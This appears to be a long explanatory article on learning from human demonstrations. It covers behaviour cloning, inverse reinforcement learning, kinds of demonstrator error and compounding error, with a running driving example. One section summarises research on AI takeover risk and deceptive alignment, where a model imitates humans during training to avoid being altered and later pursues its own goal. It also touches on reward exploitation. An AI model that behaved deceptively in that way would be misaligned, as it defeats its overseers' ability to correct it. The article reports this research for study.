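# Human Demonstrations in Machine Learning: Ground Truth or Fallible Evidence

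## What a demonstration is and how machines learn from one

Learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from records of people performing it. An engineer who wants a robot arm to fold towels can steer the arm through the motion a few hundred times and train a model on the recordings. A company that wants a language model to answer customers can pay people to write good answers and train the model on them. The approach suits tasks that are easier to show than to specify, such as driving through a busy junction, which millions of people do every day although nobody has written a complete set of rules for it.

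People make mistakes when they demonstrate a task, and those mistakes enter the training data. Some developers train the machine to copy the recordings as faithfully as possible. Others infer what the person was trying to achieve and train the machine toward that goal. Others ask people to rank, filter or correct the recordings or the machine's own attempts. The choice depends on whether developers treat a record of human behaviour as ground truth, meaning the reference against which a machine's output counts as right or wrong, or as fallible evidence about what people want.

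### Basic terms

A *demonstration* is a record of a person doing a task. In robotics, it pairs observations from cameras and sensors with the person's actions at each moment. For a language model, it pairs a prompt with a written answer. Sagheb and Losey (2025) note in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* that people can demonstrate by guiding a robot arm by hand, steering it remotely, or indicating the correct action on a screen. The person is the *demonstrator*, a term that leaves open how good they are at the task. Much of the literature instead says "expert", which Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) define in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* as one or more "proficient agents", human or otherwise.

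A *policy* is the learned rule that maps what the system observes to what it does or writes. *A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Argall, Chernova and colleagues, 2009) describes learning from demonstration as developing policies from examples that map states to actions, where a state is the situation in which the system has to act. A *reward* is a number that scores how well behaviour serves a goal. For a car, it might rise with progress along the route, fall a little with harsh braking and fall enormously with a collision. A *judge* is a person or system that rates, compares, filters or corrects behaviour after it has happened, such as a passenger, a clerk grading video clips, or a model trained to predict the clerk's grades. The same person can both demonstrate and judge, and may be more reliable in one role than in the other.

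The rest of this discussion uses an invented example. A firm fits cameras to the cars of a thousand ordinary drivers and records the video along with steering, throttle and brake. The firm wants a system that drives safely, legally and without needless delay.

### What the firm can do with the recordings

The simplest option is *behaviour cloning*, which turns driving into a prediction problem. For each recorded moment, the model predicts the steering and braking, and the training program adjusts the model to reduce the difference between its prediction and what the driver did. This is ordinary supervised learning, the same kind that trains a model to label photographs. On roads that resemble the recorded ones, the resulting policy does roughly what the drivers would have done. Nobody has to state a goal, and the car does not have to drive during training.

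*Supervised fine-tuning* is behaviour cloning applied to a pretrained model, usually a language model that has already learned to predict text. People write answers to a range of prompts, and further training makes the model more likely to produce answers like theirs. The observation is the prompt plus the answer so far, and the action is the next piece of text. Learning to drive from demonstrations is similar. Dhaval Shroff, who worked on Tesla's driver-assistance system, described its learned planner as "like ChatGPT, but for cars", according to the trade news site Teslarati.

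*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with recordings of behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain them, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches by trial and error for a policy that earns a lot of it. The inferred reward might show that the drivers trade speed against comfort at a certain rate and put avoiding collisions above almost everything else. A second stage then trains a policy on that reward. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as learning the "why" of behaviour, where copying learns the "how", and note that a recovered reward can still guide a policy when conditions change, sometimes to better performance than the expert's. The inference needs an error model, which is an assumption about how people's actions depart from their goals, because a rolling stop could come from a driver who values the saved seconds or from one who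 was not paying attention.

In the remaining pipelines, people judge behaviour that already exists. They can do this after the policy has tried the task. In *Learning by Demonstration with Critique from a Human Teacher*, Argall, Browning and Veloso (2007) had a teacher critique a simulated robot's attempts to intercept a ball, and the robot's policy combined the critique with the original examples. People can also filter recordings before training. Greenspun (2023), in *From Elon Musk, the book*, quotes Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, which says that by early 2023 Tesla's planner project had analysed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars. Musk told the human labellers who graded the videos to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do", and the videos that met this standard were used for training. People can also step in while the policy is running. *DISEIL* (2026), a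 paper on choosing which demonstrations to collect, describes interactive methods in which an expert corrects the learner in the situations it reaches.

### Four ways a demonstration can be wrong

Whether an action is wrong depends on the standard. In the driving case the standard is the firm's goal, and a recorded action is wrong if another would have served that goal better. This is stricter than judging the action by the driver's own intention. Sagheb and Losey define the ideal action as the one the teacher meant to show, and error as the difference between that and what the teacher did. Under a literal reading of their definition, a driver who fully intends to roll through an empty junction makes no error.

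A *slip* is the easiest case. A driver who normally brakes in good time reaches for the radio and, once, brakes late. The word has the same sense in workplace safety, where *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, guidance from Ireland's regulator, the HSA, describes slips as simple, frequently performed actions that go wrong. Slips are the standard example of *random error*, a mistake that varies from one attempt or driver to the next and has no preferred direction. They fit that definition only approximately. Britain's regulator, the HSE, warns that "human failure is not random", and distraction makes drivers brake late far more often than early. Slips are still close to random because their causes are scattered across drivers and moments, but fatigue can change that. Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026), in *Good in Bad (GiB)*, collected robot demonstrations from five people without technical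 backgrounds and found that long tasks tired them. If the firm recorded every driver at the end of a night shift, late braking would no longer be random, because the drivers would all be tired.

A *habit* is an error that recurs. Most drivers do not stop fully at a stop sign when they can see that the road is clear. *Stop Sign Compliance*, a compilation of observational studies, includes a 1988 study by McKelvie and Schamer in which compliance fell to 15% when no other vehicles were present. This is a *shared error*, one that most demonstrators make in the same direction. It can also be serious. In *Important Safety Recall*, a 2022 letter to owners, Tesla classified as a safety defect a software feature that let cars pass through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. The feature was not learned from drivers, but the recall shows that the standard for a machine can be much stricter than common practice.

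Safety specialists would call the rolling stop a violation, meaning a deliberate departure from a rule, and keep "error" for unintentional acts. A camera records the same movement whether or not the driver meant to roll through. The psychological boundary between violation and error is also uncertain. Mattsson (2019) observes in *Network models of driver behavior* that later researchers treated the distinction as proven when its originators had offered it as a hypothesis, and that a violation such as speeding may itself cause a driver to miss something.

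A driver with a *false belief* can handle the car flawlessly and still do the wrong thing, such as holding a steady 60 km/h on a street where the limit is 50 because they think it is 60. Whether the error is random or shared depends on where the belief came from. Different people misremember the limits on different streets, so those errors are random. A sign hidden behind a tree, or a limit that the council lowered last month, misleads nearly everyone in the same way. *Dimensions of aberrant driving behaviors and their association with road traffic injuries* (Rezapur-Shahkolai, Taheri and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 800 drivers in Hamadan, Iran, about fifty undesirable behaviours. Unintentionally exceeding the speed limit had the third-highest average frequency. The survey question does not separate drivers who were wrong about the limit from those who were not watching the speedometer, so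 the result gives only a rough indication of how common such false beliefs are.

Finally, some errors come from *limits of body or viewpoint*. A parked van hides a cyclist, and the driver does not slow down. The speed was reasonable given what the driver could see, but a camera on the car's roof had the cyclist in view. A driver's foot also takes time to move between pedals, and a policy that copies the driver's timing copies this delay. Human drivers mostly share these errors because they sit at similar heights and have similar reflexes.

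Bodies also matter when a demonstration succeeds but is a poor one for a machine to copy. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) gives the example of an operator who teaches a robot to pick up a spoon by the edge of its head, a grip that may slip when the robot tries it. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) deals with motions that the robot cannot perform at all.

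Written demonstrations go wrong in the same ways. Someone who writes answers to train a language model may mistype a number, pad every reply out of habit, repeat a popular misconception, or answer without having seen the relevant document.

*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) summarises a different classification by Kaiser and colleagues, who listed five problems with demonstrations: unnecessary actions, incorrect actions, unmotivated actions, a wrongly specified intention, and a scenario too limited to generalise from. The last problem can occur even when no one makes a mistake. For example, every recorded driver may have driven perfectly, but none of them in snow.

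### The learner's own errors

Training on recordings of a thousand perfect drivers could therefore still produce a bad policy. The model may fit the recordings poorly or face conditions they don't cover. It may also blend two sound choices into an unsound one. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path goes straight into it. Small mistakes can also carry the car into positions that no recorded driver was in, where, as *DISEIL* describes, further mistakes accumulate. Careful drivers rarely drift onto the verge, so their recordings contain few examples of steering back onto the road.

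Sagheb and Losey distinguish the ideal policy that the teacher wants to convey, the imperfect policy that the teacher follows while demonstrating, and the policy that the robot ends up with. Demonstrator error is the gap between the ideal policy and the teacher's actual one, and learner error is the gap between the teacher's actual policy and the robot's. Eliminating learner error does not reduce demonstrator error, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) concludes that even perfect imitation of flawed demonstrations can degrade performance.

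The usual check on a cloned policy misses mistakes copied from the driver. The firm sets aside some recordings, runs the policy on them and counts how often it agrees with the driver. Disagreement may reveal learner error, but a rolling stop that the policy reproduces faithfully counts as agreement. More recordings from the same drivers will usually reduce the learner's errors but not the rolling stops the drivers share.

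A crash alone also doesn't show what caused it. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) describe a robot whose gripper closes without securing a cup. They stress that the missed grasp has several possible explanations, including an outdated position estimate, an unsuitable grasp and late execution. If the robot's policy was learned from demonstrations, another possible explanation is that the person who showed the grasp did it badly.

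### Target or evidence

Treating demonstrations as ground truth means counting a learner as successful when it matches them. *Programming-by-Demonstration for Long-Horizon Robot Tasks* (2023) uses the strictest version of this standard. It defines a policy as consistent with a demonstration if the policy reproduces what the user did from the same starting environment, and the learning task is to find a policy consistent with every demonstration. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis use a looser version, in which the main objective is to replicate the expert's behaviour and the learner is not generally supposed to outperform the expert.

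Judging a car by whether it matches the recorded drivers is convenient, because the same recordings can be used for training and testing. But this test can't identify the drivers' mistakes. If the drivers roll through a stop sign, a car that stops there fails. If one driver stops and another rolls through in identical conditions, no policy that always acts the same way can match both, and preferring the better driver requires a standard other than matching.

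Treating demonstrations as evidence means holding that they bear on what people want from the system, but that other things can outweigh them, such as the traffic code, a crash report or a judge's verdict. Somebody then has to decide how much each recording counts and what may override it, and they can decide badly. For example, if a firm records no sound, drivers who slow down because they heard a siren look like noise in the data until someone realises why they slowed.

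Treating a demonstration as ground truth and treating it as evidence differ partly in degree. Sagheb and Losey's method allows for the possibility that the teacher meant something slightly different from what was recorded, within a radius that the designer sets small for experts and larger for novices. At a radius of zero, only the demonstrated action is left. A single pipeline can also use both approaches in turn. Tesla's labelers treated the drivers' videos as evidence when they graded them, and the selected videos then became the training target.

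Each of the four mistakes needs a different comparison to bring it to light.

| Mistake | In the recordings | Random or shared | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | One late application of the brake | Random, unless a common cause such as fatigue lies behind it | Other recordings of similar situations |
| Habit | Rolling through stop signs | Shared | A standard from outside the recordings, such as the traffic code |
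| False belief | 60 km/h in a 50 zone | Either, depending on the source of the belief | The fact that the driver lacked, such as a map of speed limits |
| Limit of body or viewpoint | No slowing for a hidden cyclist | Mostly shared | Another viewpoint, or the outcome |

Sojib and colleagues compare recordings and count a demonstration as bad when it is inconsistent with the majority, assuming that good demonstrations outnumber bad ones. This can catch the late braking, but at a junction where only 15% of drivers stop, it would mark the ones who stop as bad. A human judge could apply the traffic code, but a judge who also rolls through stop signs may give full marks to a clip of someone doing the same. A comparison could take place at several points in a pipeline: when someone selects the recordings, when training fits one policy to all of them or infers a goal behind them, when the policy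 drives and a person can take over, and when a judge scores the result. At which of these steps could each kind of mistake be detected, and what information would that require?

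## The case for copying demonstrations directly

Developers who copy demonstrations directly do their checking before training starts, by deciding whom to record and which recordings to keep. They then treat those recordings as the target. The case for this approach is that a faithful copy of competent but fallible people is good enough for many purposes, and that trying to improve on the copy can introduce errors that are harder to predict than human mistakes such as rolling through a stop sign.

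### The loss and its ideal solution

Behaviour cloning trains a policy by minimising a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the policy predicts the recordings. For N recorded moments, where sᵢ is the situation and aᵢ the demonstrator's action, the loss is

L(π) = −(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the policy gives the recorded action. The loss is zero if the policy gives every recorded action a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as any of those probabilities approaches zero. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) uses this objective for robot arms. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) uses the same objective for supervised fine-tuning of language models that operate websites. The actions there are tokens, the fragments of text that the model produces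 one at a time, and a filler word counts as much in the loss as a word that decides what the model does.

Suppose 15% of drivers stop at an empty junction and 85% roll through. If the policy stops with probability q, its loss is −0.15 log q − 0.85 log(1 − q). This is lowest, at about 0.42, when q is 0.15. A policy that stops 99% of the time has a loss of about 3.92, and one that always stops has an infinite loss. Training therefore pushes a law-abiding policy back towards the drivers' 15% stopping rate.

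The same holds for any set of actions. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* that with unlimited data, the loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrators' distribution of actions and the policy's. The constant reflects how unpredictable the demonstrators are, which no policy can change. The divergence measures the gap between the two distributions and is zero only when they match. The loss is therefore lowest when the policy reproduces the demonstrators' distribution, including their mistakes at the rate they made them.

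### When the average of two good actions is a bad one

Many robot policies output a single number, such as a steering angle, and are trained to minimise squared error, the squared difference between that number and the recorded one. *Behavior Transformers* (2022) explains that the log-probability loss becomes squared error if the policy can represent only a single bell curve of actions with a fixed width. The loss is lowest when that curve is centred on the mean of the recorded actions.

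If half the drivers steer 20 degrees left around an obstacle and half steer 20 degrees right, a policy that always predicts 20 degrees right has a squared error of 0 on half the recordings and 1,600 on the other half, an average of 800. Predicting straight ahead gives a squared error of 400 on every recording. Minimizing squared error therefore leads the policy to drive into the obstacle, which no driver did.

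*Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) tested this case on a real robot arm that had to push a block past an obstacle. Half of the 100 demonstrations went left and half went right. A policy trained to copy them with squared error pushed the block forward into the obstacle and succeeded in none of 20 trials. A controller that used the same demonstrations to learn how far each camera image was from the goal could go around one side, and it succeeded in 95%.

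Developers can fix this without giving up copying by using a policy that can represent several separate options. Language models already can, because they assign a probability to every possible next token. Robot developers often use diffusion models, which turn random noise into an action over several steps, so different noise can lead to a left or a right turn.

Such cases are less common in practice than the obstacle example suggests. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of policy on 28 robot benchmarks. With the same network architecture, squared-error policies did about as well on most of them and fell behind mainly on high-precision tasks such as insertion. Datres and colleagues estimated that five standard simulation benchmarks average 1.0 to 1.2 distinct options per situation.

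*Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (2023) found a similar pattern on real roads. On three difficult stretches, the squared-error policy swerved towards side roads on 89% of passes, against 33% to 66% for policies that could represent several options. The test covered only nine passes per policy. Less swerving also did not reduce how often the safety driver had to intervene over the whole route, because such stretches made up little of it.

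### Simple training and no score to exploit

Datres and colleagues say cloning is popular because it needs neither practice runs nor a reward. Training is also stable, because the recordings stay the same while the policy changes. In reinforcement learning, the policy's behaviour generates the data, so a bad update can spoil the data for the next one.

A policy trained on a reward can also learn to exploit it. If the firm rewarded its car for progress and penalised hard braking, the car might learn to brake too gently for a pedestrian. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, warn that even a reward that rarely departs from the designers' aims can lead to very bad outcomes. But a cloned policy can lower its loss only by predicting fixed recordings better, so inventing a manoeuvre that no driver performed does not help it.

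Other road users also know what to expect from a car that stays close to human driving, and the firm can learn a good deal about the car's likely faults by watching the drivers it copies.

### Choosing good demonstrators

If the policy will copy whatever it sees, the obvious way to improve it is to show it better demonstrations. The best-known test of this idea with language models is *LIMA*, in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 prompts with answers, without reinforcement learning or human preference data. They took 750 of the examples from online communities such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves in a uniform, helpful tone, and took the other 50 from an existing dataset.

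Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They usually preferred LIMA to Alpaca, a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better 65% of the time against DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, and 43% of the time against GPT-4, then the state of the art. In a separate test on a smaller model, filtering 2,000 Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale.

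Zhou and colleagues proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis* to explain these results. According to this hypothesis, a language model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a few consistent examples are enough to fine-tune it.

The comparison between LIMA and DaVinci003 doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback, because the models also differed in pretraining. LIMA itself relied on human judgment. Its Stack Exchange examples were top-rated answers with a score of at least 10, so thousands of users had voted on them before Zhou and colleagues made their own selection. The experiment therefore supports copying demonstrations that people carefully selected before training.

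Later research partly supports the preference for small, well-chosen sets. According to *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026), studies have repeatedly found that such sets can rival or beat large, weakly filtered ones. In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) derived conditions on data size and quality under which discarding examples lowers error, even with an imperfect selector. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, for long reasoning problems, many passes over a small set beat fewer passes over a larger one with the same number of training updates, though the paper does not establish why.

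Other results favour more data. *From Macro to Micro* (2025) compared sets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 examples and found that larger sets generally produced better models, although some smaller, more diverse sets outperformed them. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) increased the number of examples from 5,000 to 15,000 and cut the loss on unseen examples by about 20% on a leasing dataset and 8% on a security dataset.

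The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Loss on unseen examples shows how well a model predicts more answers from the same source, not how good its own answers are. Zhou and colleagues found that perplexity, which is computed from that loss, did not track the quality of LIMA's answers, and they chose the final version of the model by hand.

### The safety argument for imitation

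Some researchers fear that a sufficiently capable AI system could take control from humanity and cause its extinction. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a system trained purely to imitate people would probably not do so. Their argument runs as follows:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few people who did gain it would accept human extinction.
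3. A system that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of a human, and easy to tell apart from one.
4. An advanced system trained to imitate humans will probably imitate them well, so it will probably not do this.

An earlier mathematical result supports the inference from good imitation to safety. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) studied an imitator that can hand decisions back to the demonstrator when it is unsure. They proved an upper bound on the probability of an event under the imitator if that event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout. The imitator needs help less and less often as it learns.

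The first premise is weaker evidence than it seems. No human has taken total control, but none has had the means to, so the recordings contain little about what people would do with such power. This matters more if a copy of human behaviour could become far more capable than the people it copies.

David Krueger raised a different objection in a 2019 post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* Human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model that learns to predict them well should contain something like a planning process. The model is unlikely to reproduce that process exactly, so it might plan towards goals that people don't share, and a capable planner with almost any goal has reason to seek resources and influence. In Krueger's example, a person plans only a limited number of steps ahead, and the model might learn the same planning without the limit because a rule with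 no limit is simpler. Krueger was unsure how serious the problem was, and said that small errors of imitation might be harmless or that developers might be able to rule out models that plan.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a system clever enough to take over the world should also be able to tell human planning from unlimited planning. Humans leave plenty of evidence of the difference. Even someone who spends hours wording one paragraph doesn't first seize the world's resources to make sure it comes out right. A model that predicted unlimited planning would fit the recordings badly, and training should correct it if a small change is enough. A model that planned like a human in most situations but without limit in a few would be more complicated than one that always planned like a human.

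This reply is most convincing for a model that has finished learning. During training, a neural network might learn to plan in general before it learns the limits that people put on their plans, and it could be dangerous in between. The argument from good imitation doesn't settle whether this happens, because that depends on how training unfolds.

Cohen and Hutter also consider *deceptive alignment*, in which a model with its own goal imitates people during training to avoid being altered, then pursues that goal later. They argue that such a model would still need a part that predicts what a human would do. During training, the scheming part would only approve that prediction, which a fixed setting could do equally well. Training should therefore repurpose the scheming part or gradually remove it. They also argue that a model trained only to predict doesn't need to represent itself as persisting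 across training updates. These arguments about what training would tend to produce are not backed by experiments.

The safety argument addresses only extinction, so it does not rule out a car that rolls through stop signs. The argument also applies only to pure imitation. Cohen and colleagues point out that developers train leading language models further with reinforcement learning, using a penalty to keep the result close to the imitative model. They show that this penalty does not reliably constrain an advanced system that is maximising a reward.

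### Compounding error

The main technical objection to cloning concerns what happens after the policy's first mistake. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that small errors can add up much faster than the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

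J(clone) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost of a trip, T is the number of decisions in it, and each decision costs between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is how often the policy chooses differently from the demonstrator in situations the demonstrator reaches.

If mistakes had no effect on later decisions, a policy that errs once in 1,000 decisions would have an expected extra cost of at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 on a trip of 100 decisions. But suppose the first mistake puts the car on the verge, where it has no examples to follow, and every later decision is wrong too. A first mistake at step 1 then adds 100 to the cost, one at step 2 adds 99, and so on down to 1. With a chance of at most 0.001 at each step, the expected extra cost is at most 0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1), or 5.05. The theorem's bound, T²ε = 10, is higher because it also covers policies whose mistakes cluster at the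 start of a trip, where they add the most cost. Doubling the trip to 200 decisions raises the bound to 40.

Ross and colleagues note that some tasks are this bad, but the formula describes the worst case. If the car can get back into its lane within a second or two, the total error stays much closer to 0.1. In Ross and colleagues' DAgger method, the demonstrator labels situations that the policy itself reaches, which can also make the error grow only roughly linearly with the length of the task. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* applies the same reasoning to language models that carry out long tasks, because each step builds on text the model has already written.

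In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra showed that the quadratic bound can be too pessimistic for cloning with the log-probability loss. Their analysis is based on whole trips instead of single decisions. Suppose training chooses among a million candidate policies, one of which matches the drivers exactly, and the drivers always act the same way in the same situation. A candidate that would depart from the drivers on 1% of trips has a probability of only 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, of matching all 1,000 recorded trips. Applying this reasoning to all the candidates at once gives 95% confidence that any policy that fits every recording departs from the drivers on at most about 1.7% of trips. The calculation does not depend on the number of decisions in each trip.

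The expected extra cost is then at most 1.7% of the highest possible cost of a trip. If that maximum is fixed, as when a crash costs 1 and a safe arrival costs 0, the bound does not grow with the length of the trip. If every decision can add to the cost, the bound grows in proportion to T, which is still much slower than T². When drivers vary in what they do, the guarantee is weaker and improves more slowly with extra data.

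The result depends on several assumptions. The set of candidates must not grow with the length of the trip, which is reasonable if the same rule governs every decision. One candidate must also be able to match the demonstrator, an assumption that fails when drivers respond to a siren but the firm recorded no sound. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies such cases, in which no available policy can copy the expert exactly.

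The policy must also be able to match individual actions exactly. This is possible for words but not for steering angles, where it will always be off by some fraction of a degree. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show that the error of a simple cloned policy can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the demonstrator is perfectly consistent and small disturbances die away on their own. More complex policies can avoid this exponential growth, and so can demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends both kinds of remedy.

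One such remedy, *action chunking*, is now almost universal in large robot projects. The policy predicts a short sequence of actions from one observation and carries out some or all of it before taking another observation. Lazzati and colleagues confirmed that this reduces compounding error, but also found another reason it works. In 90 simulated tasks, each with 50 human demonstrations, the best predictor of a person's action was the camera image from ten steps earlier, not the current one. Policies that acted on old observations did as well as policies that used chunks, so part of the improvement seems to come from copying people's delays more accurately.

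All these bounds measure the distance between the policy and the demonstrator. In Ross and Bagnell's formula, the demonstrator's own loss is a separate term that stays the same even when ε is zero. If a route has ten empty junctions with stop signs and the drivers roll through 85% of them, they commit 8.5 violations per trip on average, and so does a perfect clone. Random slips may partly average out in training, but a habit that most drivers share does not. To get below 8.5, the firm has to record better drivers or find a standard outside the recordings.

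## The case for inferring the goal behind imperfect demonstrations

A driver who brakes late while reaching for the radio still wanted to stop in good time. If the firm could infer that goal and train the car to pursue it, the car could avoid braking late and drive better than the people it learned from. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts this, but it needs a model of how people err, and most of the debate about the method concerns that model.

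### Starting from a perfect demonstrator

The first methods assumed that the demonstrator makes no mistakes. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, and Pieter Abbeel and Ng developed it in 2004. The learner is given the possible situations, the available actions, how each action changes the situation, and the demonstrator's behaviour. It searches for a reward under which that behaviour is the best available. Many rewards meet this condition, including one that gives every action the same score and so makes all behaviour equally good. As Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) recount in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, both methods therefore select the reward under which the demonstrator beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

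Abbeel and Ng also showed that a learner can match a demonstrator's performance without finding the true reward. Suppose the firm describes each trip by three features: its length in minutes, the number of times the car braked hard, and the number of stop signs it rolled through. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, but nobody knows the weights. If the drivers average 20 minutes, two hard stops and 8.5 rolling stops, a car with the same averages earns the same reward whatever the weights are. It also rolls through as many stop signs as the drivers do, because the method still treats the demonstrations as ground truth, even though it matches trip totals rather than each pedal movement.

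A learner that assumes perfect demonstrations also handles inconsistent behaviour badly. If a person faces the same choice ten times and picks A eight times and B twice, both choices can be optimal only if A and B are equally good. The learner then cannot use the eight-to-two split to infer which option the person prefers.

### The Boltzmann error model

The usual remedy is to assume that people choose better actions more often, but not always. In the *Boltzmann* model, which psychologists and economists also use, the probability of choosing action a is

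P(a) = exp(βV(a)) / Σ exp(βV(b))

V(a) is the value of action a to the person, and the sum runs over every available action b. The number β describes how reliably the person picks valuable actions. When β is large and positive, the person nearly always picks the best action. When β is 0, the person is equally likely to pick any action, and when β is negative, the person tends to pick the worse ones.

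Suppose that, for the person who picked A in eight of ten trials, A is worth either one unit more than B or one unit less, and that the two possibilities are equally likely before the trials. If β = 1, a person who prefers A picks it with probability e/(1 + e), or 73%, and a person who prefers B picks A 27% of the time. Each choice of A multiplies the odds that the person prefers A by e, about 2.72, and each choice of B divides them by e. After eight choices of A and two of B, the odds that the person prefers A are e⁶, or about 403 to 1.

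| β | Chance of picking A if A is better | Chance of picking A if B is better | Odds for "prefers A" after 8 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 403 to 1 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| −1 | 27% | 73% | 1 to 403 |

The same ten choices can therefore be strong evidence for a preference, no evidence, or equally strong evidence for the opposite preference. Repeating the experiment a thousand times would not help, because someone who prefers A with β = 1 makes each choice with the same probability as someone who prefers B with β = −1. The second person may be trying to choose B without knowing that somebody has swapped the labels on the two boxes.

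*Maximum-entropy* inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, extends this model to whole sequences of actions. It starts from Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the policy match the demonstrators' average features. Many policies do so, and the method picks the most random of them, so that the policy shows no preferences beyond those needed for the match. If actions have predictable results, this leads to the Boltzmann formula with trips in place of single actions:

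P(trip) ∝ exp(θ · f(trip))

Here f(trip) is the list of features and θ the list of weights. If results are uncertain, the method computes the value of each action a in each situation s by looking ahead:

Q(s, a) = θ · f(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next situation s′, which the discount factor γ reduces slightly because it lies in the future. V is the value of a situation to someone who chooses among its actions by the Boltzmann rule. During training, the program compares the demonstrators' average for each feature with the policy's. If the drivers brake hard less often than the policy does, the program lowers the weight on hard braking. It keeps adjusting the weights until the averages agree.

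Matching averages limits what the method can achieve when demonstrators vary in skill. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* that if such demonstrators supply equal amounts of data, the resulting policy earns exactly the average of their rewards.

The firm could go further and train a car to maximise the inferred reward. This would remove rare slips, because the model assigns lower reward to uncommon actions, but it would make habitual violations more frequent. If drivers roll through 85% of empty junctions, the Boltzmann model with β = 1 assigns rolling through a reward log(0.85/0.15), or about 1.73 units, higher than stopping. A car that maximises this reward rolls through every time, so it commits more violations than a clone.

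### How a wrong error model distorts the goal

People also make mistakes that follow a pattern, and a model that assumes human errors are random tends to treat the pattern as a preference. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans describe several cases in a post on inverse reinforcement learning. In one, someone walks to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes they knew this will infer that they wanted a walk rather than a drink. In another, someone keeps forgetting their password, and the algorithm infers that they like resetting it.

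Steinhardt and Evans also ran a simulation of procrastination. Alice has nine days to write a paper. The work is tedious, and the reward for finishing shrinks slightly with each day of delay, so a rational person would do it on the first day or never. Alice does it on the last day. After six days, a model that allows only random error gave a very high probability that she did not care about the paper. When she finished it, the model's estimate of how much she cared went back to roughly where it had started, because the whole sequence was now explained by a high level of random error. A second model, which also allowed for people who give too much weight to the present, never gave a high probability that Alice did not care.

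Predicting a person's behavior more accurately does not reliably reveal their goal. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal but a few small errors about how the person plans could predict fewer days correctly.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the goal

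Armstrong and Mindermann turned this problem into a general argument. They describe a person as a reward paired with a *planner*, which turns rewards into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and bad habits. An observer sees only the behaviour and must infer the pair that produced it.

Armstrong and Mindermann first show that any reward is compatible with any behaviour. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. With this planner, the same driving is consistent with a driver who wants to arrive safely, one who wants to crash and one who wants nothing. Collecting more recordings would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Two more familiar kinds of ambiguity are less of a problem. Doubling all rewards doesn't change which action is best,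 so uncertainty about their scale is harmless. The other kind disappears if the observer can watch someone who acts optimally in enough different environments.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Scientists do this when several theories fit the same data, and a planner that ignores its reward looks like a cheat. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. They find three absurd pairs that are about as short as any explanation can be:

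- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else.
- The person always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else.

Any program that generates the behaviour can express one of these pairs with only a few extra lines. A realistic account of a person has to contain much more. For example, people's willingness to pay for goods shifts when they have just seen an irrelevant number, and a full account would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

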